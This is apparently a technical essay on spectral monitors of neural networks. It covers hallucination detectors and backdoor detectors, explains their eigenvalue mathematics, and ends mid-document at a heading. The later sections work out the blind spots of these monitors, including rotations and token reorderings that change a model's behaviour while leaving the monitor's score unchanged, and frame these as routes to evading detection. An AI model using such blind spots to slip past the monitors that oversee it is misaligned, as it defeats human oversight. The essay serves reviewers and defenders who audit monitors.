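# What Spectral Summaries of Neural Network Activations Leave Out, and What That Means for Evasion

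## Eigenvalues, invariance and why monitors use them

A spectral monitor is a detector that monitors a running neural network using the eigenvalues or singular values of matrices inside it. These values describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in certain directions. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries but only a thousand eigenvalues. A square matrix's spectrum is the full list of its eigenvalues, including repeats. A monitor usually uses less than the full list, such as the ten largest values or the gap between the two largest. Here, a spectral summary is any set of numbers computed only from eigenvalues or singular values.

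Much of the recent work tries to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a language model that are false or unsupported by its sources. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies the idea to mistakes in tool use, and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the spectrum over a sliding window as the model writes. Other researchers apply the same mathematics to a model's weights, to find hidden backdoors or recognise a stolen copy.

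### The activation matrix and the attention matrix

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most language models now use. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one (512 in the original model). A stack of layers updates these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately. The numbers are the model's hidden activations, and each place in the list is called a dimension or, loosely, a neuron.

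Stacking the lists gives the activation matrix, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Here is a toy version for a three-token text and a model with only two dimensions:

| | dimension 1 | dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 |
| sat | 1 | 1 |

Call this matrix $X$. Some authors turn it on its side, with tokens as columns, which makes no difference to its singular values.

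The attention matrix comes from the other part of the layer. An attention head computes two vectors for every token, a query and a key. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and applies a function called softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

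Entry $(i, j)$ is the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$. A model that writes from left to right must not use words that come later, so its designers add a causal mask: they set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns those into zeros. For the same three tokens one head might produce this matrix:

| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
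| sat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each head in every layer has its own attention matrix, and the original transformer had eight heads per layer. A monitor can compute eigenvalues directly from an attention matrix because it is always square, with as many rows as columns. Activation matrices are almost never square, so a monitor can compute their singular values instead.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

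Multiplying a vector by a square matrix $M$ generally changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that stays on its own line: the matrix only stretches it, shrinks it or flips it. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so:

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

Two simpler quantities help in finding eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, $\mathrm{tr}(M) = \sum_i M_{ii}$, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The determinant is the factor by which the matrix scales areas or volumes, with a minus sign if it also produces a mirror image. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ it is $ad - bc$, and for any square matrix it equals the product of the eigenvalues. A determinant of zero means that the matrix squashes some direction flat. Now, if $Mv = \lambda v$, then the matrix $M - \lambda I$ sends $v$ to zero (here $I$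 is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone). So the eigenvalues are exactly the solutions of

$$\det(M - \lambda I) = 0$$

Take the matrix

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the determinant of $S - \lambda I$ to zero gives $(2-\lambda)^2 - 1 = 0$, so $2 - \lambda = \pm 1$ and the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Their sum is the trace, 4, and their product is the determinant, 3. The corresponding eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$, which $S$ stretches to $(3, 3)$, and $(1, -1)$, which it leaves unchanged.

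The matrix $S$ is in fact $X^{\top}X$, the activation matrix above multiplied by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged). $X$ has three rows and two columns, so it has no eigenvalues of its own. It does have singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X$:

$$\sigma_i(X) = \sqrt{\lambda_i(X^{\top}X)}$$

The toy text's singular values are $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and 1. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025), which presents a method for recognising copied models, describes singular values as the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along mutually perpendicular directions. If the activations of all three tokens lay along one line, the second singular value would be zero. The more directions the tokens spread over, the more singular values are large. Several hallucination monitors measure this spread.

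An orthogonal matrix $Q$ preserves all lengths and angles, which is equivalent to $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Rotations, reflections and permutation matrices are all orthogonal. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it only reorders a vector's entries. A summary is permutation-invariant if reordering the tokens or neurons doesn't change it. It is rotation-invariant if it stays the same under every orthogonal change of coordinates, which is a far larger set of changes.

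### Attention as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. Its adjacency matrix has one row and one column per node, and entry $(i, j)$ holds the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge. The attention matrix already has this form because each token can be treated as a node and each attention weight as an edge, as Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues point out in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025). The graph is directed, since "sat" draws on "cat" with weight 0.5 but "cat" does not draw on "sat".

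Graph theorists often work with a second matrix, the Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree, the total weight of its edges. In an undirected graph, the Laplacian's spectrum reflects much about how well connected the graph is. For example, three nodes in a row with an edge of weight 1 between neighbours have Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. Removing one edge isolates a node and changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0 and 2. The number of zeros is the number of separate pieces, and a second-smallest eigenvalue close to zero means that the graph is nearly disconnected. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* uses that eigenvalue as a measure of fragmented attention. Binkowski and colleagues likewise started from the hypothesis that hallucinations are associated with a bottleneck in the flow of information between tokens.

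For a directed graph the designer has to choose which edges to count. The weights in a token's row, including its weight on itself, always add up to 1, so that total is useless as a feature. Binkowski and colleagues therefore count the attention that a token receives, itself included, and divide by the number of tokens that give it any. In the example "the" receives 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 from three tokens, an average of 0.5. The averages for "cat" and "sat" are 0.6 and 0.3, and the Laplacian comes out as

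$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.3 & -0.1 & 0 \\ -0.2 & -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix takes the name "Laplacian" from the undirected case, but its rows do not sum to zero as they do in a textbook Laplacian. The theorem that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components does not apply to it.

### Why a designer wants to ignore order

The simplest reason monitors use eigenvalues is that texts vary in length. A text of 20 tokens gives an attention matrix of 400 entries, and a text of 2,000 tokens gives one of 4 million. A simple classifier needs the same number of inputs each time, and the ten largest eigenvalues are ten numbers for either text. The monitor's output can still depend on length, though. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) count how many singular values are close to the largest one. They warn that this count can never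 exceed the number of tokens, and suggest calibrating separately for texts of different lengths.

The numbering of neurons supplies another reason, since it is arbitrary. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Consider a hidden layer in which neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, an offset $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, with a fixed function $\sigma$ (here not a singular value) applied in between. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the effect of a reordering $\pi$ as

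$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

Both sides add up the same terms, so the layer computes the same function. Each feed-forward layer in the original transformer has 2,048 inner neurons, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 5,900 digits.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists three parts of a transformer that someone can reorder without changing its behaviour: the dimensions inside an attention head, the inner neurons of a feed-forward layer, and the hidden dimension that runs through the whole model, provided that every weight connected to it is reordered to match. None of these changes the attention matrix, because the reorderings of the queries and keys cancel out. Reordering the hidden dimension shuffles the columns of the activation matrix.

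The best evidence of how much this matters in practice comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that looked for backdoors in trained networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that fed a network's weights straight into a linear classifier. Its designers then tried sorting the weights within each block by size, which removes any dependence on their order. They compared the two versions by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one, where guessing scores 0.5. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit-recognition networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 on transformers that classify traffic signs.

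Those networks had all started training from random weights, so neuron 17 in one did not correspond to neuron 17 in another. TrojAI's own test models mostly started from shared pretrained networks, and sorting lowered the score for some of them, from 1.0 to 0.80 for one image architecture and from 0.97 to 0.81 for question-answering models. Pooled over all architectures in the image round, the score was 0.99 with or without sorting. Sorting probably hurt in those cases because neurons with a common origin still line up, so their positions carry information that sorting destroys.

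Invariance to neuron numbering is a strong reason to use eigenvalues in a detector that must work across many separately trained models, or against someone who shuffles the weights on purpose. It is a weak reason for most hallucination monitors, because a monitor built for one fixed model has little to gain from ignoring a neuron order that never changes. Token order also matters, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ only in the order of their words. For a single-model monitor, the better reasons to use eigenvalues are that they provide a fixed number of inputs and take little compute.

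### What eigenvalues offer, and the price

Eigenvalues are independent of order for a reason that takes one line. Renumbering the nodes of a graph replaces its matrix $N$ by $PNP^{-1}$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix. As Zhang and colleagues show, for any invertible matrix $C$ in place of $P$,

$$\det(CNC^{-1} - \lambda I) = \det(C)\,\det(N - \lambda I)\,\det(C^{-1}) = \det(N - \lambda I)$$

and two matrices with the same determinant equation have the same eigenvalues. The rows and the columns must move together. Swapping only the rows of the 2-by-2 identity matrix changes its eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1. Singular values are more tolerant and stay the same under separate reorderings of rows and columns. They are also stable: a small disturbance of the matrix moves each of them by no more than the disturbance's own largest singular value. Eigenvalues of a matrix that is not symmetric,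 such as an attention matrix, can move much further.

Eigenvalues take little compute to find. For a text of 200 tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the activation matrix has 819,200 entries. Raimondi and colleagues work instead with the token-by-token matrix $XX^{\top}$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $X^{\top}X$ but only 40,000 entries here. Standard iterative methods can find the largest few eigenvalues without a full decomposition. The more thorough alternative is a neural network that takes in the whole matrix and is permutation-invariant by design. One TrojAI team built such a network and, according to Reese and colleagues, found that ten layers of 1,000-by-1,000 weights overflowed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. On the one round with small enough models, the network scored 0.80, against 0.67 for a version that used only histograms of weights and eigenvalues, so the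 histograms had left out useful information.

It is easy to see how that can happen. Rotate the toy activation matrix by 45 degrees, and its rows become

| | dimension 1 | dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| cat | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| sat | 1.41 | 0 |

No reordering of $X$ produces this table, yet its singular values are again 1.73 and 1. If the next layer is unchanged and contains a neuron that takes its input from dimension 2, that neuron receives 1 for "sat" in the original and 0 here. The model may then behave differently, but a monitor that uses only singular values gives both cases the same score. Eigenvalues and singular values therefore ignore much more than order. What else do they ignore, and does it matter when an attacker or a training process benefits from going undetected?

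## Finding out which numbers a monitor uses

Published monitors differ in which matrix they take eigenvalues from, which eigenvalues they keep and how they process them before applying a classifier or threshold. A reviewer should therefore start by writing down the exact matrix, the formula and every later step up to the final score. A monitor's name is a poor guide to these details, because two published designs use "spectral entropy" for different quantities, and one "spectral" detector computes no eigenvalues of the network's matrices.

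### Attention matrices

In 2024 Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, proposed an attention score that reduces a head's whole attention matrix to one number. The score starts from the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. Under a causal mask the matrix is triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. For a text of $m$ tokens, the logarithm of the determinant divided by $m$ is therefore

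$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A_{jj}$$

For the toy attention matrix of "the cat sat" this gives $(\log 1 + \log 0.7 + \log 0.3)/3 \approx -0.52$. The entry $A_{jj}$ is the weight that token $j$ puts on itself, so the score measures how strongly tokens attend to themselves. Sriramanan and colleagues combine the scores from the heads of one layer and compare the result with a threshold, which requires no training.

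They also define a hidden score, $\frac{2}{m}\sum_i \log\sigma_i$, which does the same for the activation matrix, where the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. The score is minus infinity when a text has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, because the token-by-token matrix $XX^{\top}$ then has a determinant of zero. This happens with the toy text, which has three tokens and two dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it happens only with texts of more than 4,096 tokens, but many current models accept texts that long.

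On passages from the FAVA dataset, in which human annotators had marked the errors, the attention score reached an AUROC of 0.72 with Llama-2-7B, and the hidden score reached 0.58. These figures come from layers 21 and 20, and the attention score's performance varied widely between layers. The attention score did worse on RAGTruth, a set of news summaries, where it reached 0.54 for summaries that Llama-2-7B had written itself and 0.58 overall for summaries by four other models. For the other models' summaries, Llama-2-7B only processed the finished text, so the score describes its attention and not that of the model that wrote the summary. This difference matters a great deal if the aim is to monitor that model.

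LapEigvals, the method of Binkowski and colleagues, keeps far more numbers. For every head in every layer, it computes the eigenvalues of the Laplacian $L$ built from received attention, sorts them and keeps the $k$ largest. Under a causal mask, these eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of $L$. In the toy example, the sorted eigenvalues are 0, −0.1 and −0.5, so $k = 2$ would keep 0 and −0.1.

The method joins the lists from all heads end to end. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so $k = 100$ gives 102,400 numbers for one text. Sorting discards which token each eigenvalue belongs to, but its position in the joined list still identifies its head and layer. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the training examples vary most, then reduces the list to 512 numbers. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers turns these into a probability. PCA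 is linear, and so is logistic regression until its last step, which maps a weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, so the probability depends on a single weighted sum of the sorted eigenvalues.

Even a careful paper can leave the input slightly unclear. Binkowski and colleagues refer to $k$ eigenvalues in their text, but their formula for the feature list includes the $k + 1$ largest. Their code is public, so readers can check which number they used.

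They tested the method on six question-answering datasets of 817 to 10,000 questions each, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were wrong. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that the classifiers had not trained on:

| Features | CoQA | HaluEval | NQOpen | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, heads summed, no training | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
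| Log-determinant of each head, trained | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Eigenvalues of $A$ for each head, trained | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

Most of the improvement over the attention score comes from giving a classifier each head's log-determinant separately and training it on labels, which raises the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.53 to 0.84. Replacing each log-determinant with a list of eigenvalues adds only 0.001. Switching from $A$ to the Laplacian then adds nearly 0.05. This gain comes from the choice of matrix rather than the number of eigenvalues, since LapEigvals with five eigenvalues per head beat the plain eigenvalues with a hundred on TriviaQA.

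The Laplacian's advantage is between 0.02 and 0.06 on five of the six datasets, but it does slightly worse on TruthfulQA, the smallest. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the advantage also disappears on NQOpen (0.693 against 0.694). Binkowski and colleagues trained each classifier once and reported the best of five values of $k$, so I would not treat differences of 0.01 or less as meaningful.

The method also needs a text of at least $k$ tokens, and a classifier trained for one model does not work on another with a different number of layers or heads.

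### Activations over a sliding window

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, work with hidden activations instead of attention. At each step of writing, EigenTrack takes the new token's activations from several layers and joins them into one long row. It stacks the latest $N$ rows into a matrix $H$, computes the singular values $\sigma_i$ and converts them to $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$, which are eigenvalues of the matrix $H^{\top}H/N$. From these it calculates 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, gaps such as the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, and the spectral entropy

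$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The entropy is low when one direction dominates and high when the variation spreads evenly across directions. The toy activation matrix has squared singular values 3 and 1, so their ratio is 3 and their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of these shares is 0.56, against a maximum of 0.69 for two equal values.

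Other features measure the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues that pure noise would produce. Suppose that a table has 400 rows of 100 independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance matrix has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1, but the eigenvalues estimated from the table spread out between about 0.25 and 2.25. In general, for noise of variance $s^2$ and a ratio $q$ of columns to rows, the density for large tables is

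$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi s^2 q\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_{\pm} = s^2(1\pm\sqrt{q})^2$$

between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero outside them. An eigenvalue well above the upper edge indicates a pattern that many rows share. EigenTrack measures the distance from this law in two ways: by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the observed eigenvalues become less likely under the law, and by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one distribution's mass must move to match the other.

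Anyone who reimplements this has to decide how to treat eigenvalues that are zero. A window of 50 tokens with 4,096 dimensions gives $q \approx 82$, so noise of variance 1 would produce 50 eigenvalues between roughly 65 and 101 and 4,046 that are exactly zero. The density above covers only the nonzero eigenvalues and integrates to $1/q$ instead of 1, so the distance depends on this choice.

Ettori and colleagues argue that the law is a good baseline because normalisation inside the model leaves activations centred and only weakly correlated. That seems optimistic, since neighbouring tokens and successive layers share much of their content. Distance from the law can still be a useful feature, but it is not a reliable test for noise.

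EigenTrack feeds the 22 features window by window into a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It therefore keeps the order of the windows, although the singular values of any one window ignore the order of its tokens. With the best type of recurrent network, it reached AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.94 on seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On LLaMa-7B it scored 0.89, against 0.87 for LapEigvals in the same comparison.

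The labels make these results hard to interpret. For each passage in the HaluEval benchmark, Ettori and colleagues asked the model the real question and an unrelated question written by another model. They treated answers to the real question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, with a language model as judge. The two groups differ in their prompts as well as their answers, so the classifier may partly be detecting off-topic questions.

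The size of the activations may also matter. Hallucinated sequences had larger leading and median eigenvalues, which suggests that their activations were larger overall. Overall size affects the leading eigenvalues but not entropy or ratios, so a reviewer should note which features the designer has normalised.

### Features that combine attention with activations

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses both kinds of matrix at once. It makes each attention matrix symmetric, $W = \frac{1}{2}(A + A^{\top})$, averages over the heads of a layer, and forms a textbook Laplacian from the average. In the toy example, treated as a layer with one head, the edge weights are 0.15 between "the" and "cat", 0.10 between "the" and "sat", and 0.25 between "cat" and "sat". The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0.37 and 0.63.

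One of the four features needs only eigenvalues. This is the Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.37. The other three depend on how the hidden activations lie on the graph. Smoothness compares the activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ of each pair of connected tokens:

$$\text{smoothness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\max}\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert X\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries of the activation matrix. Smoothness is close to 1 when tokens with strong attention between them have similar activations. For the toy text, the numerator is 0.65 and the denominator is 2.53, so the smoothness is 0.74.

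The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) uses the eigenvectors explicitly. Each eigenvector of the Laplacian is a pattern of values over the tokens. The larger its eigenvalue, the more sharply the pattern changes between strongly connected tokens. Noël splits the activations into these patterns and calculates the share of their squared size that comes from patterns in the upper half of the eigenvalues. For the toy text, the ratio is 0.15 if we count only the pattern with the largest eigenvalue. The fourth feature is the entropy of the shares of all the patterns. Noël also calls it spectral entropy, but EigenTrack calculates its entropy from a list of eigenvalues instead.

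If we swap the activations of "the" and "sat" but keep the attention matrix the same, the Laplacian's eigenvalues and the activation matrix's singular values don't change. A monitor that uses only those values therefore can't detect the swap. But smoothness falls from 0.74 to 0.70, and HFER rises from 0.15 to 0.25.

Noël's features therefore discard less information than a bare list of eigenvalues, but they still discard a lot. Rotating the activation matrix by 45 degrees changes none of them, because a rotation preserves the distances between tokens. Averaging across heads also removes the differences between them, which LapEigvals keeps.

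Noël tested the features on 454 proofs of competition problems, written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Humans wrote the 154 valid proofs, and models generated the 300 invalid ones. With one feature, one layer and one threshold, all tuned on the data, accuracy ranged from 86% to 96% across seven models. It was 83% to 86% under nested cross-validation, which makes those choices without using the test proofs. Always answering "invalid" would score about 57%.

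Those figures probably overstate how well the features detect bad logic, because the valid and invalid proofs in the main comparison also differ in who wrote them. The best feature for each model separated the two groups by 2.1 to 3.3 standard deviations. When Noël damaged the logic of human proofs to make 40 faulty variants, the gap in HFER on Llama-3.2-1B was 1.1 standard deviations. That effect is still large, and it is more relevant to detecting bad logic.

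The labels are also a problem. For each model, Noël relabelled as valid 33 to 51 proofs that Lean had rejected, choosing the candidates from proofs that the spectral method had classified as valid. These corrections can only raise the method's measured accuracy. Some of the new labels were surely right, since Lean can reject a sound proof because of a timeout or a missing import. But in an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, about 14% were incomplete proofs in which the model admitted failure.

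*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, also by Noël, applies the same four features to tool calls, where a model may invent a function name or a parameter. In its headline result, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2%). But only 23.6% of the flagged calls were hallucinated, so the threshold must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 with a precision of 21.7%. The feature's AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing.

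In the tool-call experiments, combinations of five features did much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama.

The direction of an effect can also change with the task. Valid proofs had higher spectral entropy than invalid ones, but in the tool-call experiments, hallucinated calls had the higher entropy. A description of the monitor's input should therefore include the layer, the threshold, and which side of the threshold counts as suspicious.

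### Weight matrices

Eigenvalues also served as backdoor signatures in TrojAI. They were computed from the weights, so they describe the whole model, not its behavior on one input. Reese and colleagues justify using eigenvalues on the grounds that an attacker might reorder the neurons, but that argument supports any feature that ignores order, including sorted weights or a simple average.

The report often uses the term "eigenvalues" where the calculation produces singular values. One team reshaped each block of weights into a matrix, computed its singular values, and used either the largest few or summary statistics of the whole list. A convolutional layer, common in image networks, stores its weights in a four-dimensional table, and different ways of flattening that table into a matrix give different singular values. Flattening does not change the mean or maximum of the weights.

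The team fed these features to standard classifiers such as random forests, along with means, norms and other simple statistics. AUROCs were 0.99 on two of three malware-detection rounds and 0.72 on the third; 0.95 and 0.99 on reinforcement learning; 0.95 on language tasks; and 0.75 on object detection. Because the classifiers received all the features together, these scores do not show how much the singular values contributed.

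A second team, which also built the permutation-invariant network, used 100-bin histograms, one for the weights and one for the eigenvalues of each layer. Its scores ranged from 0.67 on a malware round to 0.98 on a reinforcement-learning round. Reese and colleagues also found that backdoors were harder to detect in larger models, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes.

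### Histograms that share the name

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a backdoor detector called MIST. The paper uses "spectrum" to mean a histogram of activation values, unrelated to eigenvalues. MIST builds a separate histogram for each class the network predicts. It takes the values in one late layer just before the nonlinear function, scales them to between −1 and 1, and counts how many fall into each bin.

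For each class, the detector computes the distance between the histograms from before and after an update to the model. To learn what normal updates look like, Pasini and colleagues trained and then fine-tuned 15 pairs of models on clean data. MIST flags a new update if its distances are too far from those of the clean pairs, taking into account how the distances for different classes vary together.

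On ResNet18, an image classifier, MIST averaged 95% accuracy across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, compared with 75% for the best of three earlier detectors. Unlike those detectors, MIST needs a trusted earlier version of the model. MIST's accuracy fell to 89% after one more round of harmless fine-tuning.

A histogram of values and a list of singular values discard different information. The toy activation matrix contains four ones and two zeros. Rotating it by 45 degrees preserves the singular values but changes the histogram, because it produces entries such as 0.71 and 1.41. Rearranging the original entries into the rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) preserves the histogram but changes the singular values from 1.73 and 1 to 2 and 0. We can therefore infer little about monitors that use eigenvalues from evidence about MIST, or vice versa.

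### The designs compared

In this table, "eigenvectors" also covers singular vectors, the corresponding directions for a matrix that is not square.

| Design | Matrix | Numbers kept | Do eigenvectors enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check, attention score | Attention matrix of each head | Mean log eigenvalue, combined over the heads of a layer | No |
| LLM-Check, hidden score | Activation matrix of one layer | Mean log of the squared singular values | No |
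| LapEigvals | Laplacian of each head's attention | The $k$ largest eigenvalues per head, reduced to 512 numbers | No |
| EigenTrack | Activations from several layers over a sliding window | 22 statistics of the singular values for each window, in order | No |
| Noël, Fiedler value | Laplacian of symmetric attention, averaged over heads | Second-smallest eigenvalue | No |
| Noël, smoothness, HFER and entropy | The same Laplacian, with the activation matrix | One number per feature and layer | Yes, together with hidden activations |
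| TrojAI weight signatures | Weight matrices of each layer | Largest singular values, histograms or summary statistics, plus simple weight statistics | No |
| MIST | None; values of one layer before the nonlinear function | One histogram per predicted class, compared between model versions | No, and neither do eigenvalues of the network's matrices |

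## Working out what the numbers leave out

A reviewer who has the exact formula can find its blind spots with little more than pencil and paper. The reviewer lists the changes to the matrix that leave the formula's output the same, then works out which of them would change the model's behaviour. Those changes are the blind spots. The reverse check is also useful, because changes that affect the output but not the model's behaviour can cause false alarms.

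For a monitor that uses all the singular values of one layer's activation matrix, the list starts like this:

| Change | Singular values | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons, with all their weights to match | Same | Same |
| Reorder the tokens' rows | Same | Usually different |
| Rotate the activations, later weights untouched | Same | Usually different |
| Rotate the activations, and every linear layer that uses them to match | Same | Same |
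| Change only the weights of later layers | Same | Usually different |
| Scale up one neuron's output, scale down the weights that use it | Usually different | Same |

The third row deserves the most attention, because a designer who only wanted to ignore order gets it as an unrequested extra.

### Counting the loss

The set of all matrices that give the same summary is called the fibre of that summary. A small example shows what one looks like. The matrix $S$ from the first section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has eigenvalues 3 and 1. So does

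$$\begin{pmatrix} 2+\cos t & \sin t \\ \sin t & 2-\cos t \end{pmatrix}$$

for every angle $t$, because the trace is always 4 and the determinant is always $4 - \cos^2 t - \sin^2 t = 3$. As $t$ runs through 360 degrees, these matrices trace out a circle, and the circle is the whole fibre among symmetric 2-by-2 matrices. At 90 degrees it passes through $S$. At 0 degrees the matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and at 180 degrees the entries have changed places.

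A summary that ignored only the numbering of the two dimensions would be the same for those two diagonal matrices and different for every other matrix, whereas all the matrices on the circle have the same spectrum. Their off-diagonal entries range from −1 to 1, so if the matrix is $X^{\top}X$ for some activations $X$, the spectrum does not determine whether the two dimensions tend to have the same sign or opposite signs.

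A symmetric $n$-by-$n$ matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ degrees of freedom. If its eigenvalues are all distinct, the spectrum fixes $n$ of these and leaves a fibre of dimension $n(n-1)/2$. For $n = 50$, the spectrum fixes 50 of 1,275 degrees of freedom, so the fibre has 1,225 dimensions. Repeated eigenvalues make the fibre smaller. For example, the identity is the only symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all equal 1. But eigenvalues computed from real activations are hardly ever exactly equal, so the count for distinct eigenvalues applies.

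Activation matrices lose much more because they are so wide. Any such matrix factors as

$$X = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the columns of $U$ describe how strongly each token uses each direction. The list of singular values keeps $\Sigma$ and drops $U$ and $V$. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions gives 204,800 entries and at most 50 singular values, so in the generic case the fibre has 204,750 dimensions. Of these, 203,525 come from $V$ and 1,225 from $U$. Nearly all of the loss therefore concerns which directions the activations point in, and the next layer's weights depend on exactly that.

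Discarding order loses very little information by comparison. There are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ ways to arrange 50 tokens, so recording which one occurred takes about 214 bits. Recording the order of the 4,096 neurons would take about another 43,250 bits. A summary that discarded only these two orders would have a finite fibre, with no continuous dimensions.

Dimensions and bits are different units, but storing each number in 16 bits allows a rough comparison. The matrix then takes 3,276,800 bits and the singular values take 800. The difference is about 75 times the number of bits lost by discarding both orders. This counts every matrix the format could hold, but a model given real text produces only a tiny share of them, so the loss on real inputs is much smaller than 3 million bits. Still, the comparison shows that order accounts for little of the invariance.

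### Why researchers wanted rotation invariance

Permutations are a subgroup of the orthogonal transformations, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes, so a rotation-invariant measure also ignores neuron order. Research comparing separately trained networks offers a reasonable argument for invariance to all orthogonal transformations, not only permutations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that, if training starts from Gaussian random weights, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Two runs can therefore differ in their axes by chance, and a fair comparison should not count this as dissimilarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, reports an argument for going further and ignoring every invertible linear map, since a linear layer placed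 directly afterwards could undo it.

Both arguments rely on a next layer that can adapt. In a deployed model, the next layer's weights are fixed, and training fitted them to one orientation. An invariance that makes sense for comparing two networks can therefore be a serious defect in a monitor for one network.

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measured a property that a rotation can destroy. The method splits a layer's coordinates into two random halves, computes the distances between inputs separately in each half, and checks whether both halves order the pairs of inputs by distance in the same way. The score is averaged over 30 splits, and a score near 1 means that the two orderings are nearly the same. When Raju rotated a representation onto its own principal directions, its eigenvalues and rank didn't change, and CKA (centered kernel alignment), a standard similarity score, stayed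 at 1.000, but the split-half score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero.

This matters to anyone who probes a subset of neurons, because after the rotation, probing different subsets would give different results. It is not direct evidence about behaviour. Raju also found that the vision model DINOv2 performs strongly on new tasks despite ranking in the bottom quarter for this score on five of six datasets.

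### Shorter summaries

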